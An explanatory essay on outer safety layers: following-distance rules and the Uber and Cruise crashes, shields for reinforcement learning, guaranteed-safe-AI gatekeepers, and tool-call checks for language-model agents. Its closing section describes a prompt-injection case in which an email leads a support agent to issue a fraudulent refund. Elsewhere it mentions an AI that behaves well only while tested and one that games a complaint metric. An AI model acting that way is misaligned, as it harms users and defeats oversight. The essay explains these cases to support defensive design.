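When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must make what RSS calls a proper response. During the response time it may do anything except accelerate harder than $a$. After that it must brake by at least $b_{\min}$ until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it must not set off again while the gap is unsafe. A proof by induction shows that it never hits the car in front. The car starts with a safe gap, and the gap must become unsafe before a crash can happen. When it does, the formula guarantees enough room for the proper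 response, which ends with the car either stopped or at a safe distance, and the same argument then applies again. The same reasoning determines when Simplex must switch, since the gap marks the edge of the states from which braking can still prevent a crash.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked this part of RSS with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The proof confirmed that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel. The study then compiled the verified model into Python code in a way that preserved the proof, and used monitors to measure how closely a driving simulation matched the model.

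### What the checker has to take on trust

The numbers in the formula come from different places. Engineers or regulators choose $\rho$, $a$ and $b_{\max}$ in advance, and the car can measure its own speed fairly well. But the gap and the front car's speed come from perception, as does the judgement that there is a car ahead in the same lane. The braking that the rear car can rely on depends on the road surface, which it also has to sense or assume. Changing one input at a time in the example gives:

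| Change | Gap required |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| Front car's speed is wrongly measured as 22 m/s | 38 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| Wet road limits the rear car's braking to 3 m/s² | 62 m |
| Front car is treated as stationary | 68 m |

In the second row, the checker would approve a gap 5 m shorter than the one the car needs. The proof is still valid, but the checker has applied it to the wrong speed. Missing a car or pedestrian is worse, because the checker then never applies the formula to it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want at least two independent sensing systems to be able to detect any object.

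The last row shows the result if the front car could stop instantly. This assumption covers every possible case, but a fleet of cars keeping 68 m apart would obstruct traffic. Because the choice of $b_{\max}$ trades safety against usefulness, and the rear car can't determine how good the front car's brakes are, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set such values. *Vision Zero* (2019), which calls RSS a "safety seal" on a self-driving car's decisions, also makes its guarantee conditional on everyone complying with RSS.

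A conventional driving system produces a list of nearby objects that a checker can read. An end-to-end model turns sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking commands. It may not produce an object list, so the checker needs another source of information about the road.

One option is to make the main controller supply evidence that its actions are safe. *Certified Control* (2021) argues that a monitor can serve as the trusted part of a system if engineers isolate it properly and its check is sufficient to ensure safety. In its design, as Aniculaesei and colleagues describe it, the controller submits a certificate containing this evidence with each proposed action. The example uses data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The monitor then has to verify a claim that the road is clear, which is easier than finding everything on it. The controller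 must also be unable to alter the readings or leave out the ones that show a pedestrian.

The other option is to have the checker look for obstacles itself. Aniculaesei and colleagues' checker calculates a zone around the vehicle from its speed and steering angle, then uses lidar to detect obstacles inside that zone. It can stop for an obstacle without identifying it. A second check rejects blurred camera images. If either check fails, the checker can trigger an emergency stop, and only a human safety driver, in the vehicle or at a remote control centre, can release the brakes. The team tested the checker on a model car and on a full-size vehicle on a test track. The collision requirement covered only static obstacles, and the image check can't detect when the driving software misidentifies a pedestrian in a sharp image.

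*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies runtime assurance to perception, with closer cooperation between the learned component and the safety layer than in earlier designs. This cooperation could reduce unnecessary stops, but the safety argument would be weaker if the learned component could make the checker ignore an obstacle. The paper also favours using different algorithms or types of sensor over duplicating a learned component, which gives little protection because the copies can share design faults.

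### Tempe, 2018: the outer layer was off

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added its own driving system to the vehicle, a Volvo XC90. Volvo had already fitted the car with City Safety, which warns of an imminent collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. City Safety could have served as an outer layer around Uber's system, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving.

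Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that the two systems were incompatible. The systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals. The brake module also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent one. An outer layer needs priority over the inner component, but the car's designers had not provided for a second automated driver.

Uber's system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 m ahead, nearly four times the distance the car needed to stop at its maximum permitted braking of 7 m/s². But the system kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement each time. Without that record, it often predicted that she would stay where she was. The designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

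The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. During the delay, the system was supposed to verify the hazard or find another path while the operator could take over, but it did not alert her when the delay began. By the end of the delay, the system could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. It sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

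A rough calculation shows how much the limits mattered. At 1.2 seconds before impact the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s and was about 22 m from the point of collision. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to

$$\sqrt{19.3^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 22} \approx 8\ \text{m/s},$$

or about 18 mph. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 m/s² in each second. With that limit, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Removing the one-second delay alone would therefore have helped very little.

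The only remaining fallback was the human operator, and the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to respond usefully. She had been looking down towards the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving, and records showed that her phone was streaming a television programme. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also found that Uber had not taken effective steps against the inattention that automation tends to produce.

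With City Safety off, the planner's decisions reached the brakes without an independent check, which violated the layered design's no-bypass condition. The NTSB concluded that turning off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of redundancy.

City Safety might well have prevented the death. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, and automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These are the manufacturer's own results, and they assume ideal sensors. The car was also travelling at over 43 mph when the braking would have started, and the NTSB lists the pedestrian function as able to avoid or mitigate a collision only up to that speed. The simulation is still good evidence that the missing layer mattered, but weak evidence for the figure of 17 in 20. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's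 warning and braking available during automated driving, so the incompatibility was evidently fixable.

### San Francisco, 2023: the fallback caused harm

In an accident on 2 October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, did carry out its fallback, which made the injuries worse.

Most of the public detail comes from an investigation that Cruise itself commissioned. Cruise (2024) filed the report, written by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a Californian regulator. The report includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, but excludes the general safety of Cruise's vehicles from its scope. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the law firm's account and Exponent's analysis into a single timeline, and warned readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

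A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before the car hit her, and it could have avoided her by braking at once. Its collision checker predicted the impact only 0.41 seconds beforehand, and the car sent its braking and steering commands 0.16 seconds after that. It hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its front left wheel, and stopped within two seconds.

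Once stopped, the car was doing no further harm. But its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and it was designed to respond to a side impact by pulling over to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. The term means a stable, stopped state, which may not be the one with the least risk. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car set off again with the woman underneath and dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

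Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises Exponent's explanation as three errors: the car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and miscalculated its own position. All three concern perception or location, and the manoeuvre itself went roughly as designed until the wheels began to slip.

The condition that failed was therefore the fallback's contract. Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car or in its way, and the car did not establish this before it moved. A proof that the car would steer correctly and stop at the kerb would not have protected the woman. Koopman recommends that a car should not move after a collision until it has accounted for every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who might be underneath.

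Some of the simpler signals worked better than the sophisticated ones. The car had stopped tracking the woman reliably as a pedestrian before it hit her, and braked because it detected something in the space ahead. Later, one of its front wheels began to spin because her body resisted the car's movement. The car registered the wheel slip as a fault and gradually stopped, without identifying the cause. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. This supports the idea of an outer layer that reacts to physical effects and does not need to identify their causes, although this one reacted several seconds too late.

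Cruise employees called the scenario an "insane hypothetical" that nobody could expect a car to track. Koopman replies that developers' intuitions about what is reasonable should not replace a systematic analysis of hazards. A fallback is most likely to operate in strange situations, so ordinary driving is a poor test of it. The accident was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles, so those miles had provided hardly any test of what the car would do after hitting someone.

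Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear that it had hit a pedestrian, but it was already pulling over. If it had paused briefly first, they could probably have kept it where it was. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have chosen to clear the road quickly because its stranded cars had been heavily criticized for blocking traffic. He still thinks a brief wait after a detected collision is worth the disruption. No single fallback is right for every kind of stop, because an empty car with a faulty sensor should usually clear the lane, while a car that has just hit a person should usually stay where it is.

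### Safe at every moment, but unable to finish

Even a checker with perfect perception and a safe fallback can let a vehicle fail at its task. Suppose an electric van with 15 km of charge has to visit a clinic 6 km to the east and return to its depot to recharge. The round trip is 12 km, which leaves 3 km to spare. If the planner sends the van west by mistake, it can go only 1.5 km before it has to turn around, because it must cover the same distance coming back. At 1.6 km the van is still driving safely, so a collision checker would not intervene, but the van no longer has enough charge to complete its round.

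Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, built a checker for this kind of failure. Before accepting a command, it predicts several steps ahead and checks whether the vehicle will stay safe and whether it can still pass its required checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and finish with its remaining fuel. If either check fails, a fallback takes over, keeps the vehicle in its lane and slows it down.

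The new checker was tested in a driving simulator with deliberately inserted faulty commands, using 108 runs for each method. The vehicle completed 44% of its missions without any checker, 44% with a conventional Simplex design that checked only driving safety, and 73% with the new checker. The Simplex design detected none of the mission faults. A smaller test that used a learned controller as the source of commands had similar results. The vehicle completed 28% of its missions with the controller alone, 25% with a conventional safety layer and 75% with the mission-level one.

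Timing mattered as much here as it does for an aircraft near the ground. A monitor that checked only the current state detected 41% of the faults but left the success rate at 44%, often because it intervened when the mission was already hard to save. Checking one step ahead raised the success rate to 52%, and checking four steps ahead raised it to 72%. Checking further ahead brought almost no improvement.

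In all 30 remaining failures, the fallback had activated but was not enough, and 24 also involved a failure of ordinary driving safety. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the main limitation is the fallback's ability to recover rather than the monitor's ability to detect, although detection was late or absent in nine of these cases. Slowing down and staying in lane would not turn the van around. The simulations used only three random seeds and three checkpoint layouts, so the percentages may not carry over to real roads. The problem with the fallback probably will, because a checker that recognises more kinds of failure also needs a fallback that can handle them.

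## Shields and gatekeepers: permitted actions computed from a model of the world

In the earlier cases, engineers worked out by hand when an aircraft must pull up or how far a car must stay behind the one in front. A computer can also calculate such limits if engineers give it a rule to enforce and a model of how the surroundings respond to each action. When the inner component is a program that learns by trial and error, researchers call the outer layer a shield. Some hope to control far more capable AI in the same way.

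Reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, particularly needs an outer layer because a penalty for crashing has no effect until the program has crashed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) aims to let a program learn as freely as possible without ever breaking a stated rule, during training or afterwards.

### How to compute a shield

Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A learning program opens and closes the inlet valve to save energy. It starts with no information about how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and 0 to 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

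Building and using the shield takes five steps:

1. Engineers write the specification as an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. One state marks a violation.
2. They write a second automaton, the abstraction, which describes in simplified form how the tank can behave.
3. A program combines the two automata into a game. Each second, one player chooses what the tank does and the other chooses what the valve does.
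4. The program solves the game by finding the winning region, the set of states from which the valve player can avoid a violation for ever, whatever the tank does.
5. During operation, the shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to another state in the winning region.

For the first step, engineers can write the rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, and let software convert them into an automaton. $G$ means "always" and $X$ means "one second later", so the rule for a valve that has just closed is

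$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{closed}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{closed} \wedge XXX\,\text{closed})\big).$$

In words, if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must still be closed two and three seconds from now. The method covers only rules whose violation would occur at a definite moment. It covers "the tank never overflows" but not "the tank is eventually full", because a tank that has stayed half empty for a year could still fill up tomorrow.

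The abstraction leaves out whatever is irrelevant to the rules, such as the heater's energy use. It must allow for everything the real tank can do, but can otherwise be crude. The combined game for the tank has only 602 states. This is consistent with six valve conditions (open or closed, with two, one or no seconds left to wait) at about a hundred water levels, plus one state for all violations and one for all departures from the abstraction.

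The solution works backwards from the violations. The specification automaton counts any level above 99 litres as too full. If the valve has to stay open for one more second, the level could rise by 2 litres, so every level above 97 is already lost. If it has to stay open for two more seconds, every level above 95 is lost. Opening a closed valve commits it to three seconds, so the shield forbids opening above

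$$99 - 3 \times 2 = 93\ \text{litres}.$$

The upper limit of 93 litres is 7 litres below the top. Six of those litres allow for the three seconds that the valve must stay open once it is opened, and the other is the automaton's margin. At the bottom of the tank, a valve that closes must stay closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres can flow out. The automaton counts anything below 1 litre as empty, so an open valve has to stay open until the level reaches 4 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues give the same limits of 93 and 4.

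A checker that looked only one second ahead would fail here. At 95 litres it would let the valve open, since the level cannot exceed 97 litres one second later. The valve would then have to stay open, and after two more seconds the tank could need to hold 101 litres.

For a game of any size, the program starts with the set $W_0$ of all states that are not violations, and repeatedly removes the states in which the valve player might have no safe move:

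$$W_{i+1} = \{g \in W_i : \text{for every } l \text{ there is an } a \text{ with } \delta(g, l, a) \in W_i\}$$

Here $l$ is what the shield observes, $a$ is an action and $\delta(g, l, a)$ is the next state. The program stops when a round removes no states, and the remaining states are the winning region.

The winning region has the same role as the safe set in the aircraft example. The aircraft's safe set depended on one recovery manoeuvre chosen by engineers, whereas the winning region contains every state from which some strategy can keep the system safe. Each of these states has at least one safe action, so the calculation produces a fallback as well as the limits.

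Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far. A less precise abstraction therefore makes the shield more restrictive. If the engineers knew only that the inflow was at most 5 litres a second, the shield would forbid opening above 84 litres.

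### Filtering the options or correcting the choice

A shield can act before or after the program chooses. A preemptive shield gives the program a list of safe actions each second, and the program picks one. With the valve closed at 95 litres, the list would contain only "stay closed". A post-posed shield checks the program's choice and, if it is unsafe, substitutes a safe action.

Only the post-posed shield meets the no-bypass condition by itself. A list of permitted actions restrains the program only if something else ensures that the program chooses from it. This is easy to arrange in a simulation, but in a real machine it must also be verified. A post-posed shield can also be added to a program that has finished learning, without changing the program.

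When a shield corrects a choice during training, the trainers must decide what the program should learn from the correction. Suppose the program chooses "open" at 95 litres and the shield keeps the valve closed. The trainers can penalise the choice, which discourages it but does not guarantee that the finished program will avoid it. Or they can credit "open" with whatever reward the closed valve earned. The program then has no reason to avoid unsafe choices, because the shield always replaces them. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the shield has to stay in place after training in both cases. Without it, a program trained with the second method might be quite dangerous.

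The program can also submit several actions in order of preference, and the shield carries out the first safe one. This interferes less with the program's choices and lets it learn about several actions at once.

A shielded program can still find a good policy. It faces an ordinary learning problem with fewer actions to choose from, so an algorithm that reliably finds the best policy in ordinary problems will find the best one the shield permits. The proof requires that the program can observe the shield's state as well as the tank's.

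### What the experiments found

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four kinds of simulated problem. For the three with reported times, computing the shield took two seconds or less on a desktop computer.

In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured squares in order without hitting walls. One grid also had bombs, on which the robot could not stay for more than two steps, and the other had a moving opponent. Only unshielded robots finished with negative scores. Giving an unshielded robot a large penalty for unsafe actions worked less well than shielding, because that robot never reached the top score. In the grid with the opponent, the only robot to find the best route had a shield that accepted three ranked choices and did not penalise corrections.

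A simulated car learning to drive around a block never crashed when it had a shield, and it learned faster than the car without one, which was still crashing at the end of the experiment. In the water tank test, programs with and without shields both found the best policy, but the shielded ones did so much sooner. In the last test, the Atari game *Seaquest*, a submarine collects divers and has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield enforced the rules about surfacing without changing the program's score.

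These results are good evidence that a shield need not slow down learning, but they hardly test what happens when the abstraction is wrong. The grid-world shields had an exact description of the grid. In *Seaquest*, the learning program received only the screen image, while the shield got the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator.

### When the tank departs from the model

Water expands as it warms, and the tank's abstraction does not account for this. If 99 litres at 20 °C warmed to 80 °C, they would expand to about 101.7 litres and overflow, even though the valve had been operated within the rules. Learning could make the problem worse. If a nearly full tank were cheap to run, the program would learn to keep it nearly full and encounter the error far more often than a program that acted at random.

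If the tank's level rose while the valve was closed, which is impossible in the abstraction, the shield would permit every action from then on. The shield only has to work for tanks that match the abstraction, so the game counts this mismatch as a permanent win for the valve player. This convention makes sense in the proof, but in a real tank it would remove the protection just when the engineers had learned that their model was wrong. A practical system would need another layer to detect the mismatch and, for example, shut off both the valve and the heater.

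Shields are also much harder to compute for larger problems, because the states multiply. Two tanks that shared a water supply would need about $600^2 = 360{,}000$ states, and ten would need about $6 \times 10^{27}$, too many to list. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites work on harder cases, including shields for groups of learners, shields that use probabilities, and shields for learners that can observe only part of the state. Partial observation restricts every kind of outer layer, as a later section explains.

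### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar design for advanced AI. Its three components correspond to the parts of a shield. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier establishes that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model. The verifier can assess the whole AI in advance or check each output before it takes effect. As with a shield, the design does not depend on how the AI was built or whether people can understand its internals.

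Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing alone cannot make a highly capable AI safe enough. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasted. They compare the problem to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of structures later cut the collapse rate to below 0.4% per decade.

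They rank possible versions of each component by how much safety it would provide. The table gives examples from each scale.

| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | Models with a proof that they follow from the laws of physics |
| Specification | Human judges' intuitions | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | A complete statement of everything people might want |
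| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automated searches for inputs that cause failures | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The water-tank shield has a strong verifier but only an intermediate specification. That specification is enough for a tank because the main failures are overflowing and running dry.

The plan for more complicated systems is to have AI do most of the work. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a program that checks finished proofs needs only a few hundred lines of code. People could therefore use a proof from an AI they did not trust, much as Sha's verified checker made it safe to use an unverified sorting program.

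The guarantee could also be weaker than a proof of absolute safety. A shield allows for any outflow between 0 and 1 litre a second without assigning probabilities within that range. Uncertainty without probabilities is called Knightian uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to combine such ranges with probabilities. A verifier could then show, for example, that the chance of serious harm stays below one in a million for every value in the range.

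The proposal also deals with the flaw that warm water exposed in the tank. During operation, a monitor would look for signs that the world model was inaccurate and would hand over to a trusted backup if it found any. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how much an imperfect model weakens a guarantee. If a proof covers $n$ steps and the chance that the model is wrong is at most $\varepsilon$ per step, the real system obeys the specification throughout with a probability of at least

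$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at one in 10,000 and one step per second, the guarantee is 99.4% for a minute but only about 70% for an hour. This is a reason to approve an AI for short periods and verify it again before each renewal. The verification needs to include checking whether the model is still accurate, because without that check, sixty separate minutes carry the same total risk as an hour.

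### The Open Agency Architecture

The proposal grew out of David Dalrymple's earlier plan, the Open Agency Architecture. Dalrymple and colleagues credit the researcher Eric Drexler with the underlying idea of building a safe AI from separate parts that specify a problem, solve it and check the solution.

Dalrymple divided the work into modelling, planning and acting. In the first stage, people would use AI tools to build a world model that human scientists could understand, and would agree on which outcomes to avoid. In the second, a powerful AI would search for a plan inside the model, and a checker would test the plan against the specification. The system would act in the world only after the plan had passed. The AI would also work within search methods that use clever guesses only to go faster, so a bad guess would waste time without producing a false proof.

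The plan assumed that people could understand a world model detailed enough for the most important tasks, and that they could find a list of measurable features that would make a catastrophe very unlikely if the AI kept to them. Dalrymple thought both assumptions were plausible, and expected that if either was false, this would become clear before anyone deployed the system.

Critics objected that planning on this scale might need an AI with general intelligence, in which case the second stage would still contain something that people don't know how to control. Dalrymple accepted that the powerful AI would be in the second stage, but argued that the specification and the checker would keep it directed at the right goal. He also accepted that the architecture was a stopgap and would not produce an AI that humanity could trust to run things for ever.

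Another critic argued that nobody had ever steered any world this way, and wanted to start with simulated worlds much simpler than our own. Dalrymple agreed. The water tank is such a world, but a world that includes people is far more complex.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple, its first director. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that the original aim was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper, an outer layer that approves an action after verifying that it is safe. Nine teams across the UK received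 funding to develop quantitative guarantees for particular applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the strand of the programme that would have trained specialised AI for the gatekeeper, and moved the strand's £18 million to software tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

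ARIA also dropped a planned second phase of projects on physical systems. The programme had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, says that this plan assumed developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that rapid progress had proved the assumption false. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient.

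The first priority is now cybersecurity. ARIA (2026) argues in a call for proposals that a proof can confine a system's behaviour to its specification and so rule out whole classes of attack. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice about the same call, lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team building secure software. ARIA has since announced eight projects with £22 million in total funding, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

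The programme runs until the end of 2027 and has so far produced mostly groundwork. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. ARIA does not report a measured failure rate for any AI system behind a gatekeeper. It changed direction because of the pace of AI development and the politics around it, before anyone had tested a gatekeeper on a large scale, so the change is not evidence that gatekeepers fail. Part of the idea also survives, as Ammann still includes systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup among the possible applications. This design is essentially Simplex with a proof about the whole system.

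### Whether a world model can be good enough

The most basic objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the world may be too complicated to model accurately enough. A capable AI would make this problem worse, because it would search a vast number of plans for one that passed the checker, and that plan might pass only because the model was wrong about it. The learning program that keeps a hot-water tank nearly full is a mild example of this.

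Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens to match. This works when engineers know what they are uncertain about. Modeling a wider range of inflows would make the tank safer, but it would not account for thermal expansion if nobody had thought of it.

Their second reply is that an AI can be dangerous on a large scale only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would show that accurate world models are possible. This is an argument rather than evidence. Even if it holds, the AI's own model might be accurate but impossible for people to inspect, whereas the checker needs one that people can trust. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a model of human behaviour probably can't be both highly accurate and understandable. They suggest allowing for a set of things that a person might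 do. But the larger the set, the less the AI can do, just as a car that allows for the one in front stopping instantly has to keep 68 m away.

The third reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them. This is true, and it is an advantage over a trained disposition whose assumptions nobody has written down, but it does not show that the assumptions will be accurate enough. The best evidence on accuracy comes from narrower systems, where engineers have already built adequate models by hand for some aircraft and car controllers.

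### Whether anyone can specify harm

Even a perfect world model would still need a specification. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. This rule is hard to specify because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what else happens to them, and people disagree about borderline cases. Engineers could substitute something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, but a capable system might then reduce complaints by making it harder to complain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

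Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches also have to define what the AI should aim for. The difficulty of doing so is therefore a poor reason to prefer those approaches, but it remains unsolved. They also expect AI to help write specifications, for instance by finding cases in which two drafts conflict. This prediction is reasonable but has little evidence behind it so far.

Their more convincing reply is that many useful specifications are much simpler than a definition of harm. A rule that a DNA synthesiser must never produce certain known pathogens is easier to specify than a rule that it must never produce anything dangerous. Specifying the behaviour of a whole system can also be easier than specifying its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision even though nobody can define exactly which images contain a pedestrian. Engineers already write such rules routinely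 for automatic controllers, such as the rule for following distance.

Someone still has to check that the rules are the right ones. One critic of the Open Agency Architecture pointed out that people are bad at judging formal statements of even a few hundred lines. Dalrymple answered that the specification only had to rule out some of the worst outcomes, and that laws have reduced harm in this way without defining everything people value. Ammann expects the problem to grow as AI produces more proofs, because trust will then depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions. The programme is funding tools to help people examine both, which suggests it considers the problem unsolved.

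### Proofs about a model and machines in the world

The remaining objection is that even if the specification were right and the model looked accurate, a proof would apply only to a mathematical description, while the actual system runs on hardware that can overheat, wear out or come under attack. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

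One response is to extend the proofs to the hardware, showing that each sensor, memory and processor meets its own specification and reveals any tampering. The proofs would still rest on assumptions, though ones closer to physics. Even a perfect model of physics could not by itself show that a drug was safe, because safety also depends on facts about human cells that people can learn only by observation. The other response is to use the monitor and backup, which the aircraft cases support in principle, within the limits of the sensors.

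The strongest evidence that proofs can hold up in practice comes from HACMS, an American military research programme. Ammann reports that its formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. One of those components was seL4, a small operating-system core that keeps programs separate from one another. The attacks were a much harder test than a simulation because the testers were looking for gaps between the proof and the machine. But the work needed for such proofs has grown steeply with system size, and a rule about which programs may use which parts of a computer's memory can be stated without modelling how people behave.

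## Language-model agents: rules enforced on tool calls

A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software carries out some of that text as commands and returns the results to the model, repeating until the task is finished. Each command is a tool call, which contains the name of a tool, such as "send email", and its arguments, such as the recipient and the message. Unlike the model's reasoning, a tool call has a fixed structure, so a short program can check it before the software carries it out.

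Agents need such checks partly because of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's text as one stream of words and may follow either.

### Where a layer can stand

For example, a language-model agent might handle customer support for an online shop. A customer emails that the 60-dollar lamp in order 1001 arrived broken. The same email tells the agent to refund 600 dollars to a bank account that the shop has no record of. The agent obeys and proposes a refund with that order number, amount and account.

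A layer at the tool call checks the call's arguments against a rule. If the rule is that refunds may not exceed the purchase price, the layer blocks this refund, but it would have allowed an attacker's request for only 60 dollars.

A layer that tracks data flow also records where each argument came from. The account number came from an email, which anyone could have written. If the rule accepts only accounts from the shop's payment records, this layer blocks the refund at either amount.

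A layer in the operating system or the network controls what the agent's software can reach. It matters most when the agent can write and run code, because that code could contact the payment company directly and skip both other checks. If the network carries the agent's traffic only to the program that checks tool calls, the direct connection fails. But this layer can't distinguish a fair refund from a fraudulent one, because it handles only connections to addresses. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) similarly notes that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, an injected instruction can still leak data in a plausible message.

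The network layer therefore provides the no-bypass condition, which a later section examines, and the other two layers apply the rules. None of the three would stop a customer who lied about the lamp and asked for a $60 refund to the original card.

### What a refund rule can guarantee

Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in *Agent Safety is a Box* for putting the limits outside the agent, and illustrates this with the company's products. In his design, the agent runs in an isolated environment whose only opening is a gateway that holds the tools and applies the rules. Network controls stop the agent from sending anything except through the gateway. Brooker thinks training and careful prompting make agents more successful but cannot make them safe, because people use agents for their flexibility, and it is hard to constrain what a flexible system might come up with.

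In his example, the gateway permits one refund per order, of no more than the purchase price. If a shop has 10,000 orders with prices $p_i$ that average 40 dollars, the total refunded is at most

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} p_i = 10{,}000 \times 40 = 400{,}000\ \text{dollars}.$$

No prompt injection can raise this figure, and nobody has to understand the model to calculate it.

The rule does not ensure that each refund is justified. If 3% of orders normally justify a refund, justified refunds total about 12,000 dollars, so a model that refunded everyone would cost the shop 33 times as much without breaking the rule. The shop could add a second rule that sends refunds to a person once the total reaches 20,000 dollars. That would cut the worst-case total by 95%, but it would delay justified refunds whenever the shop shipped a faulty batch of lamps.

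To enforce the rule, the gateway also has to take the purchase price from the shop's records, because a price supplied by the agent could be wrong, and keep a record of which orders have already been refunded. The simpler sample policy in Brooker's essay permits any refund below 500 dollars, regardless of the purchase price or earlier refunds. With that policy alone, an agent could repeatedly refund 499 dollars on the same 40-dollar order.

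### AgentSpec: rules with triggers and checks

AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a small language for writing rules of this kind, each with a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send 100 dollars to Bob. The trigger is a proposed transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the enforcement is to ask the user first. The agent can therefore send the money without asking if Bob is the user's son, but must ask if he is a new colleague.

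Other enforcement methods stop the agent, carry out a different action, or tell the model which rule it was about to break and let it choose again. Letting the model choose again is the weakest fallback because it relies on the component that just made the mistake.

The clearest test used a simulated household robot. In one task, someone tells the robot to fill a mug with water and pour it over a laptop. The robot can fill the mug and find the laptop, but a rule stops it from pouring because the laptop is not on a list of things that may get wet. Without rules, the robot carried out between 0% and 79% of the dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. It carried out none when the rules were enforced, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%.

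In a second test, Wang and colleagues gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions. The agent tried to run code for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. That is 91% of the 364 programs that remain after excluding two of the 25 categories, in which the code did not contain the flaw the instruction had asked for. The team inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless and let them run. In a third test, the rules prevented violations in all eight situations in which a self-driving car had broken traffic law.

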